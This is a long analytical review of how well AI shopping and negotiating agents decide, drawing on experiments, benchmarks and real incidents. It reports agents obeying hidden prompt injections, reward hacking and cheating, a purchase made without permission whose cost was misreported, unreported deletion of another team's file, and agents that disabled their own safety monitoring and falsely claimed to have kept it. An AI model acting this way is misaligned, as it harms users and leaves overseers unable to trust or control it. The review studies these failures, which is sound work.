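Some ethicists also want to rely less on people's explanations. Hawkins (2023), in *Affect, Values and Problems Assessing Decision-Making Capacity*, discusses critics who think tests of cognitive abilities sometimes give the wrong verdict. Appel (2026), in *Irrational People Have Rights Too*, objects that such tests disqualify patients who have firm, long-standing preferences but cannot justify them to a doctor's satisfaction. He would instead look at the patient's values or, if nobody knows them, at whether the patient's preferences are consistent.

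Appel is concerned about people whose decisions are better than their explanations. AI agents may have the opposite problem. Examining the choices themselves helps in both cases, but consistent choices would not be enough to show that an agent decides well, since it could consistently pick the wrong flat for someone.

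## Controlled experiments on AI agents that buy, negotiate and follow instructions

Researchers can study an AI agent's choices directly by giving it a budget and a simulated shop, then changing one detail and running the purchase again. In these experiments, AI agents read most contract terms correctly and almost never buy a product above a stated price limit. But they often buy on little evidence, fail at tasks they have already completed once, and sometimes obey instructions that the other side has hidden in a message. Models differ widely, and a model that does well on one measure may do badly on another.

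### Understanding contract terms

*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) tested whether AI models could reconstruct a clause hidden from a contract, given a neutral description of a dispute about it. The models succeeded 53% of the time from the description alone and 61% of the time when they could also read the rest of the contract. Most of their success therefore did not depend on reading the contract, and probably came from general knowledge of how such contracts work.

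General knowledge is a better guide to ordinary leases than to unusual ones. When the models did not have the terms of an unusual contract with an artist, their accuracy on it fell almost to chance. A test of how well an agent reads leases should therefore include unusual ones, since an agent could do well on standard leases while hardly using the text.

*A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis* (2026) tests three models on whether each of 10 contracts covers each of 58 situations, and compares their judgements with an answer key. The models mostly understood the terms, but when a contract had no clause about a situation, they often treated that as a reason to refuse the claim. The correct answer was that the contract did not deal with the situation. An agent that makes this mistake might reject a good flat because the lease doesn't mention cats.

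Sometimes the terms are missing because the seller never published them. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) gives the example of an instruction to book a round trip for up to $200, with one carry-on bag and a full refund for cancelling within 24 hours. An agent can check an offer against this instruction only if the seller's pages state the total price and refund terms precisely. A page with enough detail for one shopper's instruction may lack a term that another shopper's instruction depends on. A capable agent should notice the missing term and ask its user.

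### Appreciating when to ask

Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (*Preference Is Not Permission*, 2026) tested whether shopping agents ask when they should. They took real shoppers' concerns, such as whether shoes would fit, from Amazon reviews. For each shopper they wrote a case in which everything favoured the purchase, then changed one detail at a time, for example by removing all information about fit. Sixteen models decided whether to buy. Fifteen people read cases from the same set as if they were the shopper and chose between "don't buy", "confirm first" and "buy automatically".

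The researchers told the models that the user had delegated the purchase and did not want to be interrupted unless truly necessary. The models then bought in 39% to 87% of cases where the person had not authorised an automatic purchase. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate, and GPT-5.5's rate was 51%. The models asked for confirmation in only 4% of cases, whereas people wanted them to ask in half.

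These rates depend heavily on the instruction. When the user said to buy only if certain and otherwise ask, nearly every model held back if the product information was missing or contradictory. When the user said to just buy the best match, the models held back in only 60% of such cases. The Gemini models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 still held back nearly every time, while some smaller models almost never did.

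In 60% of the purchases made on weak evidence, the model had recorded that the evidence was missing or conflicting. As in cases under the volitional test for contracts, these agents identified the problem but did not act on it, so they would have passed a test that only asked them about the evidence.

Shimizu and colleagues had a second, cheaper model check, before each purchase, whether the product information answered the shopper's concern. If it did not, the agent had to ask the user. The check stopped all sixteen models from making any purchases on weak evidence. Under the most permissive instruction, it produced 181 requests for confirmation, compared with 657 if the agents had asked about everything. However, the researchers had deliberately created the gaps in the product information, so these were probably easier to spot than gaps on a real store's page.

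It is hard to say how often an agent should ask for permission, because people disagree. Even when everything favoured the purchase, in 37 of 63 answers people did not let the agent buy automatically. Agreement between people was only about 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Part of the disagreement came from consistent differences between people, since a simple statistical model given 30 to 40 of one person's answers typically predicted about 79% of that person's other answers. The participants were contacts of the researchers and included two of the researchers themselves, so the general public may answer differently.

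A regulator could therefore test whether an agent follows its own user's rule about when to ask first, rather than set one rule for everyone. When Shimizu and colleagues gave each model a short card describing one person's preferences, unauthorised purchases fell to between 11% and 48%. But the models also missed 36% of the purchases the person wanted them to make, up from 15%.

Asking questions also matters when users leave out requirements. *EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) contains 662 shopping tasks. Some requirements appear in the request, some in a profile that the agent has to look up, and some only in the answer to a question the agent has to ask. The best of seven models chose the right product in 57.1% of tasks, and the models met hidden requirements less often than visible ones. A tenant who forgets to mention her dog would similarly depend on her agent to ask about pets.

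### Reasoning that survives a change of wording

Good reasoning should give the same answer when only irrelevant details change. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures how large a price increase a seller's wording can offset. The choices of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, did not change when a rating appeared as 9.6 out of 10 instead of 4.8 out of 5. But telling it that nine in ten buyers keep a product, instead of that one in ten return it, offset a price increase of 22.3%, or about $40 on a $180 vacuum cleaner, even though both statements give the same information.

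In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), an AI agent chose from nearly 4,000 sets of products that differed in position on the page, badges, price and ratings. The researchers fitted a statistical model that gives each feature a coefficient. A feature with coefficient *b* multiplies by e^*b* the odds that the agent chooses the product over an otherwise identical one.

In September 2025, the coefficient for an "Overall Pick" badge was 2.183, so the badge multiplied the odds by about 9. The coefficient for the logarithm of the price was −1.957. Dividing one by the other gives the price ratio that would exactly cancel the badge:

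e^(2.183 / 1.957) ≈ 3.05

If the estimates are taken at face value, the agent was as likely to choose a $180 vacuum cleaner with the badge as an identical one without it for $59. It is reasonable to give the badge some weight, because a store may award it for quality, but a threefold price difference is hard to justify. By the same calculation, a place in the top row offset a 40% higher price, even though a product's row is a much weaker sign of its quality.

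Instructions can reduce these effects. When the researchers told the agent to ignore position and prioritise price, the badge offset a price increase of only about 4%. But the agent also gave much less weight to customer ratings, so a user who tried to correct one bias would have changed other parts of the decision. *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets* (2026), which reviews this kind of research, notes that different AI models also make substantially different choices from the same products.

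Agents can also give too little weight to details that matter. In Shimizu and colleagues' study, models still bought the product in 89% of cases after receiving information that it was a poor match for the shopper's taste. In the terms of the Mental Capacity Act, the models had the relevant information but did not use or weigh it.

Human shoppers are also susceptible to badges and wording, and courts do not treat them as incapable for that reason. A fair standard for software would therefore have to tolerate some inconsistency. But a model's weakness can affect far more people than one shopper's, because millions may use the same model and a seller who discovers the weakness can design a page to exploit it.

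### Keeping to limits on every run

AI agents follow a clearly stated spending limit well. When Shimizu and colleagues priced an otherwise ideal product 20% above the shopper's stated limit, the models bought it in only 0.4% of cases. Even models that bought at every price below the limit stopped above it. But the researchers stated both the price and the limit clearly, so they did not test whether agents notice less obvious charges, such as a delivery fee on the last page of a checkout.

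Limits that change partway through a task are harder for agents to follow. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) had 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, negotiate refunds, bills, deposits and sales for a simulated user. Liu told each model which offers it could accept alone, which needed the user's approval and which it had to refuse. Liu then checked 1,435 negotiations per model against duties from the Restatement of Agency, such as acting only within actual authority.

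The models accepted an offer or shared a protected document without the necessary approval in 2% to 23% of negotiations. In some scenarios the user tightened the limit during the negotiation, and 13% of the agreements that followed met the old limit but not the new one.

τ-bench (tau-bench), from 2024, is a widely used test of whether agents follow rules every time. An agent handles simulated customers who want to return goods or change flights, and must apply the company's rules on refunds and fees, as *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) explains. The retail part has 115 tasks and a database of 1,000 orders, according to *CAST* (2026). Later versions cover telecoms, banking and spoken conversations. The agent works for the store rather than the shopper, but a shopper's agent also needs to follow rules consistently.

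τ-bench measured how often an agent completes the same task on every one of several attempts. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites its best-known result, in which GPT-4o completed 61% of the retail tasks on one attempt but only 25% on all eight attempts.

The gap between the two figures comes from multiplying probabilities. If an agent has the same chance *p* of completing each task, and its attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding on all eight attempts is *p*^8.

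| Chance of success on one try | Chance of success on all eight |
|---|---|
| 61% | 1.9% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 99% | 92% |
| 99.9% | 99.2% |

If an agent places one household order a week and has a 99% chance of getting each one right, it has only a 59% chance of getting through a year without a mistake.

GPT-4o's 25% is much higher than the 1.9% in the table because some tasks are easier than others. Two agents could each complete 60 of 100 tasks on a single try. If one always completes the same 60 tasks and never the other 40, it completes 60% of the tasks on all eight attempts. If the other has a 60% chance at every task, it completes only 1.7% of them on all eight. The consistent agent is much safer to use, because a tester can find the 40 tasks it cannot do and bar it from attempting them.

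Some leading models now behave more like the consistent agent. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gives results for 507 business tasks that each model attempted 20 times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 58% of the time on a single try and an estimated 47% of the time on all 20. Claude Opus 5 had the highest rate for all 20, at 48%. Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, completed 94% of the tasks at least once, but its estimated rate for all 20 was only 18%.

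A developer could truthfully advertise Kimi-K3's 94%. That figure is useful to someone who can discard failed attempts, such as a programmer, but not much use to a tenant, whose agent signs the lease only once.

An agent can also be consistent by failing every time. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests self-restraint in analytical work, where an agent has to decide whether to go ahead, divert the task or stop. Among the tasks that called for diverting, 11 of 13 agents had no task on which they got every decision right in all three attempts, and the best agent did so on only 11% of tasks. GPT-6 Astra was completely consistent on the tasks that called for stopping, because whenever it succeeded on one attempt, it succeeded on all three. A capacity threshold for AI agents would need separate results for going ahead, diverting and stopping.

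### Losing to a better negotiator

Weak models sometimes agree to deals that lose money. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) describes simulated bargaining between buyers and suppliers, with 60 negotiations per model in each condition. When delay reduced the value of a deal, at least one side lost money in 22.4% of the agreements reached by the least capable group of models. The figure was 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the most capable group. The pattern was the same when delay did not reduce the value of a deal.

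An agent can make a profitable deal that is still much worse than it could have gotten, so avoiding a loss is a low standard. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence that less capable agents predictably do worse against stronger ones. Information also affects how agents bargain. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), suppliers' agents with better information made higher opening offers and conceded less, and in one condition the two sides almost never reached agreement.

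The ability an agent needs may therefore depend on its opponent. *The Agentic Web* mentions a proposal to give agents credentials so that they deal only with others of similar capability. This would not affect the purchase of a vacuum cleaner at a fixed price, but it could matter to a tenant who uses a free AI agent to negotiate rent with a large landlord's expensive one. The restriction might also leave the tenant with fewer flats to choose from.

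Negotiating agents often lose money by revealing the worst deal their user would accept. In Liu's experiment, models disclosed this limit to the other side in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. In a dispute over an internet bill, one agent asked for a $165 credit but added that the user would not go below $145, and it got $145. Liu had programmed the other side to exploit any such disclosure fully, and real negotiators may be less ruthless.

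The models breached at least one duty to the user in 48% of the 13,755 agreements they reached. The best model achieved the right outcome without a breach in 75% of negotiations and the worst in 6%, compared with 92% for a simple program with fixed rules. Liu did not test the leading commercial models, and switched off or limited the reasoning that some models can do before answering, so the most capable agents might do considerably better.

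### Manipulation and undue influence

Liu also varied what the other side said while keeping its economic behaviour the same. Embedding an instruction to the agent in the other side's message raised the share of negotiations with a breach by 16 percentage points, and a false pretext for requesting private information raised it by 4. False urgency and invented legal limits had no statistically detectable effect.

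Other experiments found stronger effects from ordinary sales tactics. When Shimizu and colleagues' models were allowed to buy freely, a low-stock notice made them 12 percentage points more likely to buy a product with too little information. In each of 40 runs in *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026), another trader asked a simulated trading agent six times to join in harmful trades. Framing the matter as losses rather than gains made the agent 15 points more likely to agree. The sample is small, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

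Sellers can sometimes benefit without deception. Microsoft researchers built *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which customers' agents search for businesses, negotiate with the businesses' agents and pay. Every model they tested strongly favoured the first offer it received, so responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering better quality. A landlord could profit from this by automating replies.

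Contract law can protect people who give in to improper pressure, even if they have full capacity. Under the doctrine of undue influence, a court can cancel a contract that someone obtained by abusing a position of trust or power, for example if a carer persuaded a dependent patient to sell a house cheaply. Judges look at the relationship and at how the agreement came about, and evidence that the weaker party had independent advice can help the stronger party defend the contract.

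The doctrine suggests that testers should examine AI agents both with and without a seller trying to manipulate them. A person who decides well alone may decide badly under someone else's influence, and an agent that otherwise chooses sensibly may likewise fail when a seller tries to manipulate it. The second model that checked purchases for Shimizu and colleagues would play a role similar to independent advice, provided that the seller could not manipulate it too.

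Undue influence is a poor basis for cancelling the contract. The shopper is the contracting party and felt no pressure, and an ordinary store has no position of trust over either the shopper or the software. A court would probably find it easier to treat a hidden instruction as fraud. Article 8 of the UN model law might also help, because a seller who plants an instruction has good reason to know that the user did not expect the result. Neither approach requires the court to decide whether the agent was capable.

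The agent's developer is closer to the trusted carer, since users rely on its product for advice. But cancelling a sale because of the developer's influence would be unfair to a store that knew nothing about it.

### Cheating on the task

An AI agent can also satisfy whoever checks its work without doing the job properly, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a flat-hunting agent might mark every lease as "early exit confirmed" because its instructions require it to tick that box.

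The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often 20 models cheat across 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 models in 8.0% to 19.5%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and did not report it.

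The gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be due to chance, but the order near the top is less certain. Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times. If that means 125 runs per model, GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% corresponds to one run. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 extends from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though Faisal reports that it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

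An agent that rarely cheats may still be unsafe in other respects. Google's newest models were among the strongest on Gray Swan's separate test of resistance to instructions hidden in outside material. If a threshold averaged the two results, an agent that cheats on half its tasks could pass because it is hard to manipulate.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models that almost never cheat on standard tasks do so more often on harder versions. The important test for a flat-hunting agent may therefore be a search with no suitable flat, where the honest answer is that it found nothing. In the same study, simple changes that closed loopholes cut cheating by 88% without making the agents less successful.

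Agents may also copy cheating from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents in total. When Vaid told agents that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's work. The rate was 94% among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. A developer who tests one agent alone could therefore miss how it behaves in a team, for example when one agent finds flats and another fills in the applications.

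Published cheating rates may also be too low. The UK's AI Security Institute uses an AI model to look for cheating in long records of agents' actions, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the results as lower bounds because the model can miss cases. A regulator that relied on automated marking would have the same problem.

### How far simulated shops can be trusted

A simulated shop is good for finding causes. Shimizu and colleagues changed only the product information, so they could show that this change made some models stop. The percentages are less informative about real shopping, because researchers choose how often a product lacks information or a landlord lies. A model that fails half the traps in an experiment would not necessarily fail in half its real purchases.

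The stakes are also artificial, since no one in these experiments loses a deposit or has to live in the wrong flat. Shimizu and colleagues' participants might have allowed fewer automatic purchases if their own money had been at risk. Simulated users answer promptly and never contradict themselves, so asking them for approval is easier than asking a busy tenant.

A model may detect that it is being tested. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, cites a report by Anthropic on signs of such awareness in its model Claude Opus 4.6. An agent that detects a test might act more carefully than it would with a real customer, or less carefully because nothing is at stake. Realistic pages help somewhat. When Shimizu and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with long, web-style product pages, five models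 still responded to missing information, though slightly less than before. The short format is therefore less likely to have caused the result, but the models could still have detected that the shop was fake.

Scores also go out of date quickly. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs, and its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, cheated in 4.1%. GPT-4o's result on τ-bench is still widely cited, although OpenAI has released many stronger models since. Results can also get worse. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, the coefficient for a product in the top row rose from 0.344 in August 2025, enough to offset a price increase of about 17%, to 0.659 in September, enough to offset an increase of 40%.

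## Reports and surveys from real use

Outside the laboratory, AI agents have run small shops, traded their users' belongings and bought groceries that nobody told them to buy. These cases involve real goods and money, and they include some mistakes that researchers would be unlikely to think of simulating. The reports are good evidence that a kind of mistake happens, but they are poor evidence of how often, because nearly all of them come from AI developers, journalists and banks, who chose what to publish.

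### An AI agent as shopkeeper

For about a month in spring 2025, an AI agent ran a shop in the San Francisco office of the AI company Anthropic. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and a tablet for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* explains that the agent, which used the company's model Claude Sonnet 3.7, decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers. Its instructions were to make a profit and included a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, restocked the fridge and played the wholesaler without telling the agent. The agent's email tool could not send real emails, so its orders never bound an outside supplier.

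The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. Its largest loss came from stocking metal cubes, which had become popular after an employee's joke, and pricing them below cost. It gave discount codes to people who pressed for them, and for a time told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

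One employee asked why the shop gave Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of its customers. The agent called this an excellent point and announced it would stop offering discount codes, but it resumed within days.

The agent also claimed to have signed its contract with Andon Labs in person, at the home address of the cartoon family in *The Simpsons*. Anthropic could not fully explain this episode, which lasted about a day. Courts therefore have reason to be careful with an agent's own account of what it agreed to.

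The trial involved one agent in one office, and Anthropic chose which stories to report. The customers were Anthropic employees who immediately tried to make the agent misbehave, so they were probably harder to deal with than ordinary shoppers. The trial cannot show how often such an agent would fail in an ordinary shop, and the model is now long out of date.

### Newer models and more controls

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop did better in a second phase. The agent used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and the shop had branches in New York and London. As the phase went on, weeks when the shop lost money became rare.

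Anthropic had also changed the agent's tools and instructions. The agent could always see what it had paid for each item, could collect payment before ordering, and had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic counts these compulsory procedures among the most effective changes. But it kept adjusting the set-up, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the better models. Because the agent had no access to a payment system, it also had to check with a human before every purchase, so it did not earn the profits unsupervised. For a capacity threshold, this favours testing the whole product, including its checks, rather than the model alone.

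One of the new controls was a second AI agent that acted as chief executive and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items fell by half. But the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief executive ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same weaknesses, and Anthropic suspects the business made money in spite of it.

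The agents were weakest when customers led them away from selling snacks. An engineer proposed a contract that fixed the price of 400 pounds of onions for the following January, with each side paying the other any difference from the market price. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The shopkeeper agent also responded to a report of theft by offering an employee work as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It had no authority to hire anyone.

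Many human managers would have missed the onion statute. The job offer is the more serious failure because the agent only needed to know the limits of its own role to avoid it. The agent's months of selling snacks competently did not predict how it would handle an employment contract.

### Agents that traded for their users

In December 2025 Anthropic had AI agents buy and sell goods for 69 employees who volunteered, each with a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Their agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals without asking anyone for approval. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, after which the participants met to exchange the goods. The average fairness rating was about 4, on a scale where 4 meant equally fair to both sides. One man's agent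 bought him exactly the snowboard he already owned, because it had no way to check with him first.

Anthropic also ran three other markets in parallel, with the same people and goods but no actual exchange. The real market used only Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In two of the others, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Opus users completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. For the same item, an Opus agent sold for $2.68 more and bought for $2.45 less, and the median price was $12. In one case, the same buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was.

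The people with the weaker agent did not notice that it was weaker. Participants did not know which market was real, and they rated deals by the two models as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 preferred Haiku's. That split could easily be due to chance.

This weakens the argument that users can supervise their agents and dismiss the bad ones, because users won't dismiss an agent for faults they can't see. Publishing test results would help these users. Banning weaker agents is harder to justify, because someone whose agent sells a broken bicycle for $38 may still be pleased with the sale.

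The volunteers worked for an AI company, traded cheap goods with colleagues and started with money that wasn't their own. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would fare against a business trying to profit from its weaknesses. Anthropic does not recommend using agents in this way without human approval.

### A dozen eggs for $31.43

In February 2025 the journalist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an early AI agent from OpenAI, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. To let it search, he logged in to grocery services that had his credit cards on file. The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025) reports that after he walked away from his computer, Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order, then switched to the delivery service Instacart and bought eggs for $13.19. The total came to $31.43 with a tip and several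 fees, but Operator told Fowler that he had spent $19.68.

The agent was wrong about both its authority and the price. Fowler had asked it to find eggs, not to buy them, and OpenAI's rules required Operator to ask before any purchase. OpenAI admitted that the agent had fallen short of these safeguards. A spending limit of $40 would not have stopped the purchase. Fowler would probably have had trouble denying that he owed the money, because Instacart saw an ordinary order from his account with his saved card.

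Operator did better when Fowler helped it. While looking for a cheaper internet plan, it missed a minus sign and reported a price of $13 a month for a plan that was $13 cheaper than his current one. When Fowler asked for the full price including taxes and fees, it gave the correct total and pointed out that the price would rise by $16 after an introductory period.

Readers cannot calculate a failure rate from these reports, because failures are more likely to be reported than successes. A journalist who tests a new product has good reason to write about the purchase that went wrong. The AI Incident Database, which reproduces the article, collects reports of failures and does not count successful purchases. *Moffatt v Air Canada* became known because a disappointed customer brought a claim.

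### Routine instructions read as wider permission

OpenAI's account of two incidents in October 2026 concerns software work, but it bears on how agents interpret their authority. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), two agents weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out other tasks. Both had considered whether to keep the safeguards, then treated a routine instruction as permission to weaken them. In one case, the instruction was about a different step of the work. The other agent later told its user, falsely, that it had left the monitoring in place. OpenAI thinks the behaviour may be a harmless kind of over-persistence but says it has no satisfying explanation yet.

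A tenant who tells an agent not to message her during a meeting has not agreed to let it sign a lease without asking her, and a reasonable human agent would not read her instruction that broadly. A tester could check for this mistake by giving the agent a narrow instruction early in a task and seeing whether it later applies that instruction too broadly.

OpenAI found these incidents itself and decided to publish them. Nobody can work out how common the problem is without knowing how many tasks OpenAI's agents completed properly. Agents inside an AI company may also have far more access than a shopper's agent.

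### Disputed purchases and the missing instruction

A customer who disputes a card payment can ask the bank to reverse it, which is called a chargeback. The bank then has to decide whether the customer authorised the payment. This is difficult when an AI agent made the purchase. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports from a banking conference that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. In the egg case, the bank would have seen $31.43 going to Instacart, but not Fowler's request for a search.

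The customer's rights also depend on the type of card. Under US law, a credit card charge is unauthorised only if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit from it. A customer who eats the eggs has benefited, so would struggle to show that the charge was unauthorised. The debit card rules are harsher. A customer who gives somebody a debit card is generally liable for whatever that person spends, even beyond what they agreed, until the customer tells the bank that the person is no longer authorised. Both rules refer to a person, so it is unclear how they apply to software. The Consumer Bankers Association, a US trade group, sees possible gaps in both statutes but has not called for immediate regulation.

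For now, customers will probably have to pay when an agent misunderstands them. KSL's *Your AI can shop for you*, from a Utah broadcaster, says that banks including Bank of America, Capital One and ING have warned customers about the permissions they give. If a customer let an AI make purchases and it misunderstood them, the charge may stand. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, from November 2026, names American Express as the only card provider that covers incorrect purchases by AI agents. At the banking conference, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions.

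No bank or card network appears to have published the share of agent purchases that customers dispute, or how often customers win those disputes. Without such figures, nobody can say whether agents cause more disputes than human shoppers do, or whether more capable agents cause fewer than less capable ones.

Darwinium, which sells fraud detection, surveyed banks and found that 48% allow AI transactions by default and check for problems afterwards, while 31% block them unless someone has explicitly allowed them (American Banker's *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group*). By October 2026, four of the largest US banks were turning away agents that used a customer's login, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Albu adds that Bank of America wants a human to approve any money leaving an account. In November JPMorgan Chase was blocking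 purchases by agents whose users had given them a card number, although agents were already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup (PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026)). None of these policies appears to depend on how well a particular agent shops.

Banks and stores are putting more effort into records. PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) reports that in September a group of six banks called for an auditable trail from the customer's instruction to the payment. PYMNTS's *Shopify Gives Merchants Proof to Fight Agentic Order Chargebacks* (2026) reports that in late November Shopify, whose software runs many online stores, began giving merchants more evidence to fight chargebacks on agent orders. GLEIF (2026), the foundation behind a global system of identifiers for companies,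 argues that existing law can allocate liability but that there is no practical way to prove what authority someone delegated. GLEIF has an interest in this conclusion because its business is identification, but the egg case supports it.

A reliable record would have settled the egg dispute quickly, but it would help less where the instruction itself was vague. Records from thousands of purchases could also show how often each agent departs from its instructions, which a regulator would need to know before setting any threshold based on ability.

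### What people say they would delegate

Surveys suggest that people are happier to let an AI agent look for products than to let it pay. Mastercard's *The race for intent, consent* finds that consumers are open to using AI for research, but only one in ten is willing to let an agent complete a purchase on its own. In a Visa survey, 23% of US consumers said they trusted generative AI to handle payments for them, though KSL, which quotes this figure, doesn't give the survey's date or sample size. Research by Visa and the polling company Morning Consult, mentioned in American Banker's *Amex tries to 'grease the skids' for agentic commerce*, found that consumers want safeguards such as an approval step before they let agents pay.

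PYMNTS's research arm found that 52% of consumers want to choose how they pay when an agent reaches the checkout with a $300 purchase. The question was about the method of payment, so the result doesn't show that the other 48% would let the agent buy alone. The researchers chose the $300 amount. There appears to be no published survey of the spending limits people would set, or of how those limits would differ between, say, groceries and a lease.

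Visa and Mastercard sell or plan to sell payment controls for AI agents, so they benefit from a finding that consumers want more control, though the finding may still be true. The surveys' questions about trust, autonomy and payment differ, so their percentages cannot be combined into one estimate of how many people would delegate a purchase.

People's answers also change with the question and with experience. In 41% of answers in Shimizu and colleagues' experiment, people let the agent automatically buy a particular product that suited the shopper, a much higher share than Mastercard's one in ten. After Project Deal, 46% of those asked said they would pay for such a service. Both groups were small and unusual, and neither risked much of its own money. Still, someone wary of "autonomous purchases" in general may not object to an agent buying a particular pair of shoes.

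Actual use is much lower than stated willingness. Stripe's agent orders over the Black Friday weekend equaled about 0.05% of the payments it handled over the same weekend a year earlier. American Banker reports that American Express had completed "thousands" of agent payments in tests, which is tiny for a global card company. Distrust is only one possible reason, so low use does not show that consumers have judged the agents incapable. JPMorgan customers can't give an agent their card number to use, even if they are happy to, and many people have probably never tried a shopping agent.

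### Differences from the laboratory results

Real customers talked agents into things more easily than the experiments suggest. In Liu's simulated negotiations, false urgency and invented legal limits had no detectable effect. In Anthropic's office, an employee persuaded the AI shopkeeper, without any evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the new AI chief executive. The agent eventually announced that a human employee had been elected to the job. The difference is probably because Liu's counterparties followed a script, whereas the employees could try one story after another for months. A test for a capacity threshold should include people who are free to improvise.

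A second model was also a much better safeguard in the laboratory than in real use. Shimizu and colleagues' checker stopped every purchase that was based on weak evidence, while Anthropic's AI chief executive approved most of what it should have questioned. The checker only had to answer a narrow factual question, whereas the chief executive had to judge how generous a business should be. A checking model may therefore be more useful for confirming that a lease has an early-exit clause than for deciding whether the lease is a good idea.

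Liu's results and Project Deal differ less than they seem to. Liu's agents often breached their duties to their users, whereas Anthropic measured satisfaction and found its participants broadly satisfied, though they could not tell a weaker agent from a stronger one. Some of Anthropic's agents did things that Liu would have worried about. One advertised for a bicycle and disclosed its user's entire budget of $100, although it still bargained a seller down from $75 to $65.

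The two kinds of evidence agree on other points. More capable models got better deals in both, and the egg purchase fits the finding that agents rarely ask for confirmation when people would want them to. The field reports don't contradict the finding that agents respect a clearly stated price limit, since Fowler had not set one. They do suggest that extra charges are a problem, because Operator's total left out $11.75 of what he paid.

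Short experiments miss problems that appear over time. Anthropic writes that simulations "only get you so far" in predicting how agents will behave in the real world. The shopkeeper promised to stop offering discount codes but later offered them again, so a test that ended on the afternoon of the promise would have looked like a success.

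## Schemes that admit a machine by test, and a worked threshold

A regulator can let software make real decisions under close supervision, then relax the supervision as the software's record grows. This can give the regulator a longer record than a short experiment provides. Utah is trying this approach with an AI system that prescribes acne treatments.

### An AI system that prescribes acne cream

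Since October 2026, adults in Utah have been able to get a first acne prescription from software made by Nolla Health, without visiting a doctor. Prices start at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). A prescription has a legal effect because a pharmacist needs one before dispensing the drug, though it doesn't oblige the patient to buy anything.

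The software chooses from a short list of creams and gels based on photographs of the patient's face and the patient's answers to set questions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve every prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 500, the software issues prescriptions and a physician reviews them afterwards. In the third stage, physicians review only a sample.

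The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the state's pass marks. Before the software can issue prescriptions alone, physicians must have agreed with it in at least 95% of cases. It must also never have missed a "hard stop", a rule that requires it to hand the patient to a human, for example if she is pregnant or has severe acne. After that, physicians review prescriptions daily and later sample them weekly, according to ASCO AI in Oncology, but the state describes weekly reviews followed by monthly samples of at least 10%.

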